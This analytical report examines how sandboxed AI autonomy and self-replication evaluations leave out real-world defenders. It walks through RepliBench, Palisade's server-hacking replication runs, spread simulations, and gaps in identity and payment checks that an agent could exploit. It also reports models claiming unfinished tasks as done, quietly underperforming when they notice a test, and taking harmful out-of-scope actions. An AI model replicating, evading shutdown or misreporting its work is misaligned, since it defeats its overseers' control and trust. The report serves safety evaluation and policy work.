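# Missing defenders and real-world friction in sandboxed AI autonomy evaluations

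## What autonomy tests measure and what a risk threshold is

An autonomy evaluation tests whether an AI agent can carry out long tasks, such as renting servers or running copies of itself, without human help. AI developers and outside testers use these evaluations to judge how close a model is to autonomous replication, which means setting up working copies of itself on other machines and keeping them running without help. The tests usually take place in a sandbox, a closed environment where testers simulate outside services or replace them with harmless stand-ins.

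An agent in an autonomy test might have to rent a server. In a simulated cloud, it fills in a form, a stand-in for the provider returns a login, and the tester records a success. A real provider would require a name and a working payment card, and could refuse the order, ask questions about it later, or suspend the account a week after the server started. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but the simulation leaves out the company that could stop it.

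Both situations occur in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In one task, agents had to install an open-source language model on an Amazon server, using a cloud account the testers supplied. In another, a mock phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had to find its own web hosting. It filled in a real hosting company's sign-up form, met a security check and moved on, then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a second company's site. Agents have improved a great deal since 2023, so a check that deterred GPT-4 may not deter a current model, but testers can't find out if they supply the account themselves.

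### Agents, weights and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called scaffolding. At each step, the scaffolding sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened, and the model writes its next action. The scaffolding then carries out the action, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, and adds the result to the record.

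The model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests through an interface called an API to a company that runs it. The scaffolding of the 2023 METR agents called the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the weights stayed with the two companies.

These evaluations measure whether a model is able to do a task, regardless of whether it is inclined to. When a model refused a step, METR's overseers rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue. They did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score on its replication tests would not mean that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

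Testers keep the environment closed mainly to protect other people. In the 2023 study, a human overseer checked any action that would affect the real world before it went ahead, and redirected any phishing email to the testers' own addresses. More recently, AISI has run tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Scientific American reported that across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the intended scope. These occurred in 10 of the runs, and some involved sending malicious files to real people. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

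The law is another reason, since an agent that opens an account under a false name or breaks into a stranger's computer may commit an offence for which its testers would be responsible. Real servers and people to review the agent's actions as it works also cost money. A live environment also changes between runs. One METR task asked for the day's ten most-read BBC articles, so the right answer changed daily. After ten attempts from the same tester, a fraud filter may treat the eleventh differently, which would make it unfair to compare two models' scores.

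### The four steps of replication

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides replication into stages, for which its benchmark RepliBench supplies tasks. In order, an agent has to:

1. Obtain the weights. If the developer keeps them private, the agent must copy them out of the developer's systems. If the developer has published them, anyone can download them.
2. Obtain money or computing power, which is known as resource acquisition. AISI's tasks here include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a know-your-customer check (KYC), by which a bank, payment firm or provider confirms that a customer is a real and identified person or company.
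3. Install a copy, meaning the weights and the scaffolding, on the new machine and get it to work.
4. Keep the copy running through restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to switch it off.

Kinniment and colleagues gave a slightly different list. An agent capable of what they call autonomous replication and adaptation can make money, use it to get computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and notice when a strategy has failed and try another. They deliberately left out the first of AISI's steps because somebody might leak or steal the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk in that case.

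AISI points out that an agent in the real world would have to complete several of these actions in sequence while staying undetected. If an agent succeeds at each of four independent steps 80% of the time, it completes all four only about 41% of the time. Retries raise that figure if the agent is free to try again after a failure. It generally is in a sandbox, but a failed attempt in the real world may alert someone.

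The last step best shows how much a test can leave out. METR asked one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to make sure that its own scaffolding would restart after a crash. The real scaffolding ran elsewhere, so the testers put a dummy program on the machine in its place. The agent failed because it guessed the wrong location for the program and then wrote a command that would have shut the agent down if used on the real scaffolding. The task did not call for anyone to try to stop the agent, and nobody did.

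### Breaking out and running independently

News stories about "escaped" AI can refer to either of two events, and outside defences matter very differently in each.

An agent breaks out of a test when its actions reach beyond the test environment, for example into another company's computers. Its weights may stay on its developer's machines. If so, every further action depends on the model running there, and the developer can end the episode by stopping the model once somebody notices. Scientific American reported that an agent powered by OpenAI models left its test environment in this way in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The agents in AISI's open-internet tests did not break out, because AISI had given them the access they misused.

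An agent runs independently when its weights run on machines that its developer does not control. The developer cannot shut it down directly, so somebody has to find the machines and persuade a hosting company, a court or the police to act.

An agent that copies only its scaffolding is still dependent on its developer. It could install the scaffolding on a rented server and send every request to the developer's API, but that copy would stop working as soon as the developer blocked the account it used. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a model that runs without authorisation inside the developer's datacentre from one whose weights somebody, or the model itself, has taken to outside hardware. The developer's own security staff are responsible for the first case, and outside companies can do little about it. Checks by banks and cloud providers mainly affect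 agents that have to pay for outside machines.

### Failing and passing an easy test

METR chose the twelve tasks in its 2023 suite to be easier than real replication. Kinniment and colleagues were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate under messy real conditions would solve most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them probably cannot replicate. They ran four agents on all twelve tasks, 48 runs in total, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers could therefore conclude that these agents were far from being able to replicate.

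A capable agent would solve the easy tasks, but solving them does not show that an agent is capable, because many agents might solve them and still fail in the real world.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more testers can learn from a fail than from a pass. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that an agent could replicate in the real world. Suppose 95% of agents that could do so would pass the sandbox tasks, and 60% of agents that couldn't would also pass, because the tasks are easy. By Bayes' rule, a fail multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which lowers the 20% to about 3%. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or roughly 1.6, which raises the 20% to only about 28%. The easier the sandbox is compared with the real world, the closer the ratio for a pass gets to 1, and the less testers learn from a pass.

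An agent's failure on a test doesn't prove that the underlying model lacks the ability, because testers observe only one agent and other people may build better ones from the same model. Kinniment and colleagues therefore warned that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Better scaffolding could improve performance, and so could fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. For example, the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more of their tasks than a pre-release version had. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own test runs and found no models reasoning about sandbagging, although it acknowledges that its monitors could have missed some cases.

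*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, treats a success in a test as a lower bound: the system can do at least this much in that setting. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what a model can do in the world. These claims are compatible because they concern different gaps. Better scaffolding or training could raise an agent's performance above its test score. Friction, meaning anything outside the sandbox that slows or stops an agent or uses up its resources, could hold its performance below that score.

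METR expected the second gap to be larger because agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Those were agents from 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gap. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. If such a technique existed and METR had not used it, the upper bound would be too low.

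### Capability thresholds and operational risk thresholds

Test results matter because developers base decisions on them. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. An operational risk threshold is defined by a real-world result.

Example of a capability threshold: a model completes eight out of ten replication tasks in a sandbox.

Example of an operational risk threshold: an agent can keep 100 processors running for 30 days against the will of its developer.

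Both examples are invented, and developers' actual policies vary in wording. METR's description of "rogue replication" is operational, though it contains no numbers. It covers AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. An agent can evade shutdown only if someone is trying to shut it down. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes a different formulation from Anthropic, about a model "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". This wording excludes a defender by definition, so testers can check it in an empty sandbox. To check METR's wording, they would have to add a defender or estimate what one would do.

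Neither kind of threshold fully measures risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an event and the severity of the harm, so a complete risk threshold would limit both. Developers rely on capability thresholds largely for practical reasons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk and can serve as a proxy for it. The same paper suggests that risk thresholds can help set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work back to the level of capability at which a model would exceed it. For replication, that calculation requires an estimate of how often defenders or other real-world obstacles would stop an agent capable of replicating itself.

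*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Sandbox thresholds meet this requirement more easily than operational ones, because two teams can run the same ten sandbox tasks and compare their counts. An operational threshold such as "100 processors for 30 days" sounds as exact, but nobody wants to wait for it to be crossed, so evaluators have to predict whether it would be. Two teams with the same test scores will disagree if one trusts cloud providers' fraud checks more than the other does. The verdict can also change while the model stays the same, since the operational threshold becomes easier to cross if a large provider relaxes its checks. The sandbox score would not change.

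### The defences outside the sandbox

Friction can come from a defence or from an accident, as when an agent fails because a website changed its layout overnight. Four defences deserve separate treatment because people already use them against fraudsters and intruders, and a sandbox usually omits them or replaces them with simplified versions.

Identity and payment checks come first, when an agent tries to open an account or pay for a server during the second step of replication. Abuse detection starts once the account exists, as the provider uses automated and human monitoring to find customers who break its rules. Provider shutdown may follow, when the company suspends the account or switches off the servers. It most directly affects the fourth step, keeping a copy running. Human response covers the people who investigate something odd and decide what to do about it, such as a volunteer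 who rejects suspicious code, a bank's fraud team or the police.

METR gave some weight to this kind of opposition in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It expected that an agent trying to avoid detection by law enforcement or fraud prevention teams would need to carry out much more complex operations, far more reliably, than the agents it foresaw for the following six months, which have now passed. This expectation also relied on a judgement about the defenders, whose performance METR's coding benchmark did not measure.

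## What the published tests leave out

Tests built to measure replication also leave out most of this opposition, though each leaves out a different part, depending largely on how the agent is supposed to get its computing power. An agent that buys a server has to deal with a company's sign-up form, identity check and billing department. An agent that breaks into someone else's server avoids all of these, so stopping it falls mainly to whoever owns or hosts the machine.

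The best-known test of buying compute is the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025). The main evidence on breaking into servers comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Palisade Research. In its tests, agents hacked a server and installed a working model on it.

### Buying a server from a simulated company

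To design RepliBench, the institute adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a possible accident back to everything that would have to go wrong first. It started with an AI system replicating across the internet, split that into the four stages described above, and kept splitting until each ability was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks, with easier and harder variants. In its announcement, the institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one passage and 86 in another. It reports testing seven models, but the main chart covers only the five best performers.

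In one family of tasks, the agent signs up for an account on a simulated website for Amazon's cloud service. The email and text-message codes that confirm the agent's contact details are also simulated. In another, the agent has to copy a set of weights out of a protected machine, with security measures that vary in strength. Another family has the agent install copies of itself across a network, then tests whether a copy can do the same. The institute used simulated payment processors and cloud providers wherever it could.

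These simulations cover sign-up much better than what happens afterward. The institute does not describe simulating the provider's abuse team or a victim who might complain about the agent.

The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a generous measure because it is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%.

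Every model failed the identity check. The agent had to fool a deliberately simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a selfie and a photograph of a matching, fabricated identity card, and the cards were often crude. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system unless a person helped them. It also expected later models to score substantially higher on this task, because better image generators had come out after it ran the test. The result is about eighteen months old, so it's weak evidence about whether a model from late 2026 would fail. Even if a newer model passed, a real bank's check may be harder to fool.

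RepliBench scores each ability separately and never tests the whole chain. The institute, like METR with its 2023 suite, therefore draws firmer conclusions from failure than from success. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate. Developers could use such a failure as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. But this conclusion depends on replication requiring every task on the list. Forging an identity card is one of those tasks, yet Palisade's agents got their servers without showing one.

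AISI later reported that success rates across 11 of the benchmark's 20 task families rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI still judged the models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, because its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

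Models scored highest on the stages where simulation replaces the most outside opposition. Buying a server involves a bank and a provider, which the sandbox imitates only crudely. Installing a model is mostly technical work, which a sandbox can reproduce fairly faithfully. The high scores for obtaining resources may therefore partly reflect weak opposition, while the low scores for installation probably showed that the models of 2025 lacked the necessary skill. Palisade's results suggest that the best models have since acquired much of that skill.

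### Breaking into an undefended server

Palisade ran its basic test in two isolated software environments on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. One environment held the agent, and the other held a website with a security flaw the researchers had planted. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break in, find login details, and install a model and its scaffolding on the target. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

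Qwen models, whose weights their developer Alibaba has published, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights private. Instead, the Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model from files of about 119 gigabytes that the researchers had already placed on the agent's machine. The test therefore left out the first stage of replication, obtaining protected weights.

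The results that Air and colleagues give for the Claude models and two of the Qwen models are:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Working copies out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
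| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 (33%) of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse.

News reports focused on the rise from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. All of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target website in every run, then usually failed to move the weights across or get the model running. The experiment therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4 at breaking in. The break-in is also the part that real defences would make harder.

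The test was easy for several reasons. Each website had a single flaw, which was common and easy to exploit. The login details for the underlying server were stored where an intruder could find them, which is rare on real websites. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets had no web firewall, no limit on repeated requests, no intrusion detection and no security software monitoring the machine. The agent also received its target in the prompt. On the open internet, it would first have to find a vulnerable, reachable server with suitable GPUs, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it.

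One run came closer to real conditions. Palisade's researchers rented four machines from three hosting companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and started the copy, which went on to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, where the researchers stopped it. The machines and the internet connections between them were real, so distance and borders evidently posed no technical obstacle. But Palisade had planted every flaw and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. It had also rented every machine in advance, so no outside owner had any reason to notice an intruder or complain to the hosting company.

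### Whether monitoring would have caught the agents

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the study, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He considered the research valuable but thought the outcome might look far less scary in a business network with even a medium level of monitoring. An agent would have to send around 100 gigabytes through the network each time it hacked a new machine, and he thought that much traffic would expose the agent.

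Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, raised a related problem in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A conventional worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, is small, but a language model needs a lot of storage and computing power. He considered it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, to replicate itself. This limits what anyone can infer from the 81%, because Opus 4.6 was installing a smaller model with published weights.

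Air and colleagues, though not replying to O'Reilly directly, agree that a replicating agent gives off signals, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scans, but they give reasons why defenders might miss them. The agents moved and installed the files differently from run to run, so there is no fixed pattern to look for. Large transfers are routine on machines used for AI work. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report they cite by the security firm Mandiant.

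O'Reilly's point about traffic is strongest for an ordinary office network, where people have little reason to move a file of that size. A fair answer is that the agent needs a machine with powerful GPUs, and large model files are more common on such machines.

The 10-day figure is a median for intrusions in general, including some in which the intruder copies a few documents and otherwise keeps quiet. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes and then keeps a GPU busy may be noticed much sooner. A program can also cut off a suspicious connection automatically, without waiting for an investigator. The experiment had no monitoring, so it did not measure how often detection or automatic blocking would work.

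The disagreement is also narrower than the quotations suggest. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade's researchers accept that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. They argue that these barriers won't last because models are getting better at hacking. The main dispute is over how many suitable servers lack good defences now, and whether defenders can improve those defences as fast as agents improve.

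### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also published a simulator that extends its results to a population of copies. It uses the measured success rates and replication times. Every copy goes on to attack further machines, and the number of targets is unlimited. The Decoder reports that the scenario for Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours. Starting from one copy, that is a little under 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes.

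The researchers call the figure an upper limit. It depends heavily on an unlimited supply of targets, since exponential growth stops when there is nothing left to infect. If, hypothetically, an agent could find and break into only 500 suitable servers, it would fill them at the same pace after about nine doublings, or eight hours, and the other 12,500 copies would never exist. The scenario also doesn't include anyone removing copies while the rest spread.

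Opus's success rate is also hard to apply to later attacks in the chain. Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B in the experiment, so Qwen would have carried out the next attack. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its non-refusing runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% and 6% against the second and third. To keep up Opus's rate, the copies would need Opus's ability, and therefore its private weights, which the experiment left out. The simulator is best read as an illustration of how fast a model with Opus 4.6's skill might spread if its weights were freely available, it ran on the same hardware and nobody resisted.

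### Tests that start inside the machine

Other tests leave out the purchase and the break-in altogether. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked 32 AI systems to create a separate, running copy of themselves with the same functions, without giving them a procedure. Eleven succeeded. Air and colleagues give a success rate of 70% for a system built on the fairly small Qwen2.5-32B and point out that the agent had direct access to the target from the start.

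This is a test of the third stage, installing a copy. The agent has to locate its own files, copy them, start the copy and deal with any errors. A legitimate user of the machine might do all of these things, so the absence of a bank or provider distorts the result less than it would in a test of buying servers. The score can't support a claim about the other stages. On this evidence, a headline saying that an AI system "can self-replicate" would be true only of a machine that the experimenters had opened for it.

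*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, gives agents five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools and running processes in a controlled environment. It combines the results into an "R-score" for overall replication ability and uses them to sort models into categories. A common score is useful for comparing two models under equal conditions, but it cannot be converted into a chance of surviving outside the test environment, because that would also depend on companies and investigators, which the tasks leave out.

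In 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow built a prototype worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks and runs that model on the computers it takes over. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the agent detected about 80% of the vulnerabilities, exploited about 53% of those, and then replicated in 88% of cases using ready-made tools. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. The model was from 2025 and fit on a single GPU, so this result, like Palisade's with Qwen3.6-27B, did not require one of the largest models.

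### Omissions that raise a score

The worm's 37% shows how much a score can depend on whether testers count individual steps or the whole chain. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-122B had to complete nine steps to make a working copy, from finding the website to answering the first request. At least half of the runs that reached each step completed it, and several steps had success rates above 90%, but only 19% of runs completed all nine. If Palisade had tested each step separately and reported pass@10, even the weakest step, with a 50% success rate, would have scored 99.9%, assuming the attempts were independent.

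A score also rises when testers supply something the agent would otherwise have to get for itself. The 81% for Opus 4.6 applies only to an agent that already has the weights to install and the address of a vulnerable GPU server with no defences. If the agent had to find such a server itself, its chance of success per search would be 81% multiplied by the chance of finding one. An agent that found one in 5% of its searches, for example, would succeed in about 4% of them. If it were free to keep searching, it would still succeed eventually, so having to search would only delay it unless a failed search led to its detection.

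Sandboxes also tend to compress time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to publish a simple breathing-exercise app on Apple's real App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything for review, and Apple's decision came 10 days later.

People had to step in five times during that test. The agent caused one of these interventions by failing to find login details that the testers had provided. The other four came from Apple's rules or a software crash. For example, Apple blocks automated clicks on the windows that ask for a second login code, so a person had to handle them. Apple eventually approved the app, so real checks slowed a capable agent down and made it depend on human help, but they didn't stop it. The app was harmless, so the test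 doesn't show how Apple would have treated a malicious agent.

A simulated store could have approved the app in a second and skipped the login codes, which would have made the agent look faster and more independent than it was.

### Features of a sandbox that lower a score

Sandboxes can also make an agent look less capable than it is, most visibly when the agent refuses the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of Palisade's 82 runs, so its success rate is 33% excluding refusals and 15% counting them as failures. Air and colleagues excluded them, which makes sense in a test of ability, particularly as developers cannot rely on refusals in models with published weights. The 15% figure is closer to how the model behaved when asked to do the task.

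Testers can count open refusals, but subtler kinds of avoidance can look like a lack of skill in a table of scores. The AI Security Institute saw several of these in RepliBench. Some models noticed that they were in a simulated environment and then refused to continue. Some claimed to have completed a task without doing anything, and others ignored key parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Models also submitted incomplete solutions or ended their runs early despite instructions not to.

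A failed test is weaker evidence that an agent is incapable if some agents notice the simulation and quietly stop trying. In the invented example from the previous section, a fail lowered the estimated chance that an agent was capable from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose that one agent in three, capable or not, stops trying in this way. The pass rate drops from 95% to about 63% for capable agents and from 60% to 40% for incapable ones. A fail then lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 13%, because many of the failures come from agents that could have passed.

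A more realistic sandbox might raise or lower an agent's score. Convincing identity checks and slow replies from a simulated provider would give the agent more obstacles, which should lower its score. They would also make it harder for the agent to tell that it was being tested, which might make it try harder and score higher.

Technical limits have a similar effect. When an agent in Palisade's experiment broke in but failed to finish, it was usually because a file transfer timed out or the model ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Air and colleagues attribute these failures to the set-up more than to the models' abilities, and they had not tuned the scaffolding for any particular model. Someone who wanted the agent to succeed would fix such problems. The App Store test raises the same issue with outside obstacles. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier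 AI Capabilities* warns that benchmark designers have to work around incidental bottlenecks or risk wrongly counting them against the agent.

A sandbox may also offer only one route to a goal. In RepliBench, an agent that fails the simulated identity check permanently fails that task. Outside the sandbox, it could try many other companies, which don't all ask for the same proof. The simulation could therefore be stricter than reality, even though the check itself was simple.

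For the strongest recent agents, the omissions that raise a score probably matter more than the features that lower it. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of its 40 Palisade runs and took full control of the target in 35 of the other 36. That leaves little room for the test to have understated its ability to break in, while nearly every defence that might have stopped it was missing. It is less clear which effect is larger for a model like GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, or for the older RepliBench results, where it is unknown how much the models avoided tasks without openly refusing.

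### The four defences in each test

Here "absent" means that nothing in the test played that part. The App Store test did not involve replication, but it shows how the entries differ when an agent deals with a real company. A later section covers cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking tests and can include working alarms. It also covers Anthropic's trials on household devices, from which it had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

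| Test | Identity and payment checks | Abuse detection | Provider shutdown | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AI Security Institute) | Simulated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Palisade, isolated server (Air and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Palisade, four rented machines (Air and colleagues) | Absent for the agent; the testers had rented the machines | Real hosting companies, but the agent attacked only the testers' machines | Possible, but did not happen in under three hours | Absent; no outside victim to complain |
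| Fudan University | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *SOCK* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| App Store test (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*) | Real login checks, on an account the testers supplied | Real, through Apple's review | Possible, but Apple approved the app | Possible, but the app gave no cause for it |

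## Identity and payment checks on buying computing power

RepliBench is the only replication test in that table with any identity check, and the check was simulated. A real purchase of server time involves the server provider, the payment processor and the bank that issued the card. Most of their checks are meant to stop people who don't pay. They also hinder an AI agent, because it has no legal identity and usually no bank account or payment history.

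### From sign-up to a running server

Practice varies between providers, and a customer who wants one small server may never reach the later steps. With a large cloud company, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

| Step | Who checks | What the check should establish | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and phone codes | The provider | The customer controls a working address and phone number | No account opens |
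| Payment card | The bank that issued the card, at the payment firm's request | The card is active and the bank will honour a charge | The account stays inactive until the customer offers another way to pay |
| Fraud score | Software at the provider or the payment firm | The sign-up does not resemble earlier frauds | The provider declines, asks for more proof or passes the case to a person |
| Limit on new accounts | The provider | The customer pays small bills before running up large ones | The order fails until the provider raises the limit |
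| Approval of a large GPU order | The provider's staff | The customer has a plausible use for the GPUs and can pay | The provider offers fewer GPUs, asks for a deposit or declines |
| Identity documents, where the provider asks for them | The provider or a specialist firm | The customer is the person or company it claims to be | The provider declines or closes the account |

The card check is stronger than it looks because the bank identified the cardholder when it opened the account, so the cloud provider benefits from a KYC check that it did not carry out. But the card only shows that somebody once passed the bank's check, and that person may not be the one placing the order.

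Limits on new accounts matter most to an agent trying to run its own weights. Providers commonly let new customers rent ordinary servers straight away but allow them few or no GPUs. An agent that copies only its scaffolding can run on an ordinary server, so it may never have to explain to anyone why it needs the computing power.

Albeu, an Albanian news site, relayed a TechCrunch report from late 2026 that renting servers usually requires a payment method but only sometimes proof of identity. Providers have little commercial reason to ask for more, since an agent that pays its bills on time looks like a good customer.

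### What the law requires of banks and cloud providers

*Zero-to-One IDV* (2025), a paper on automated identity checks, notes that US financial institutions must run a Customer Identification Program. A bank has to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then verify the customer's identity. EU anti-money-laundering law puts similar duties on banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. Neither set of rules applies to a company merely because it rents out servers.

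In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed to extend identity checks to infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers, storage and networks. The proposal was based on two executive orders. An order from January 2021 told the department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify foreign customers' identities, and an order from October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

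According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would need their own Customer Identification Program and would have to report foreign transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models. These duties would also apply to foreign resellers. The National Law Review compared the program to the customer information that banks keep, and the legal commentary publisher Mondaq noted that companies would have a year to comply once the rule became final.

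The rule appears never to have become final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article, still treated the final rule as unpublished, though it comes from a vendor's blog, not an official source. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had been the original basis for the AI-training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order on identity checks.

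The 2023 order only directed the department to make rules on identity verification, so the checks that US cloud companies carry out today are largely voluntary, apart from duties such as complying with sanctions. Some writing makes the present law sound stricter than it is. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the order imposed identity verification on US providers.

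Even a final rule would have a gap, because it is aimed at foreign hackers and its main requirements concern foreign customers. A provider would have to ask every customer enough to find out who was foreign, but an agent working through an American's account would avoid most of the further requirements.

VOVE ID also reports that by January 2026 the department had made customer checks a condition of its licences for exporting advanced AI chips. If so, the condition would not cover an American provider that rents out chips in the United States, because it needs no export licence.

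### How much an identity check can stop

An identity document check can accept a false customer or refuse a genuine one, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose 10,000 people sign up with a cloud provider in a month and ten of them use false identities. A check that catches 90% of false customers and wrongly refuses 2% of genuine ones would stop nine impostors and turn away about 200 genuine customers. The lost business gives the provider a reason to loosen the check. Banks have the same reason, but their regulators limit how far they can loosen theirs. The share of false customers that banks accept is therefore probably lower than the share that cloud providers accept.

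RepliBench's identity task doesn't provide an error rate either, because it used one simple simulated system rather than a commercial check. Any measured rate would also go out of date quickly as forgers and checkers get better tools. *Zero-to-One IDV*, for example, describes software that verifies customers by video and searches their transactions for anomalies.

A low error rate at each company also protects less if an agent can apply to many companies. If each company wrongly accepted 5% of false customers, and their errors were independent, a false customer who applied to 14 companies would have about an even chance of being accepted by at least one. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because companies often buy their checks from the same specialist firms, and a forgery that fails once will often fail again. This makes repeated attempts less useful to the agent, as would sharing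 refusals between companies.

Proposals for sharing information mostly have a different problem in view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among several providers or countries. It cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) goes further and suggests audits of the total computing sold to each customer. A provider would multiply four numbers:

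total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × active seconds × number of chips

It would report the totals to the Department of Commerce or to accredited auditors twice a year. According to the paper, providers would probably still need a shared platform, because a customer could spread its work across several of them.

Authorities would learn a lot from these audits about a company training a huge model, but very little about a replicating agent. The invented operational threshold from earlier was 100 processors running for 30 days. If each processor has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations. The 2023 order's initial threshold for large models was 10^26, a thousand times as much. An agent could therefore cross the operational threshold without coming near the audit threshold, and up to six months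 could pass before anyone read the report.

### Sellers that ask for little

The main weakness in the friction argument is that an agent can choose its seller. Even if ninety-nine out of a hundred providers check identity thoroughly, the agent can buy from the one that takes cryptocurrency and asks only for an email address.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues, including the UC Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, accept that an agent would have significant difficulty using ordinary banks because it has no legal identity. They suggest it could use cryptocurrency instead. Whoever holds the cryptographic keys to a wallet controls the money in it, so an agent doesn't need a bank's approval to have one. They add that a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency for computing power or access to language models. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues in favour of such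 agents and predicts that they will rent GPU time through decentralised markets, where many separate owners offer hardware over a blockchain.

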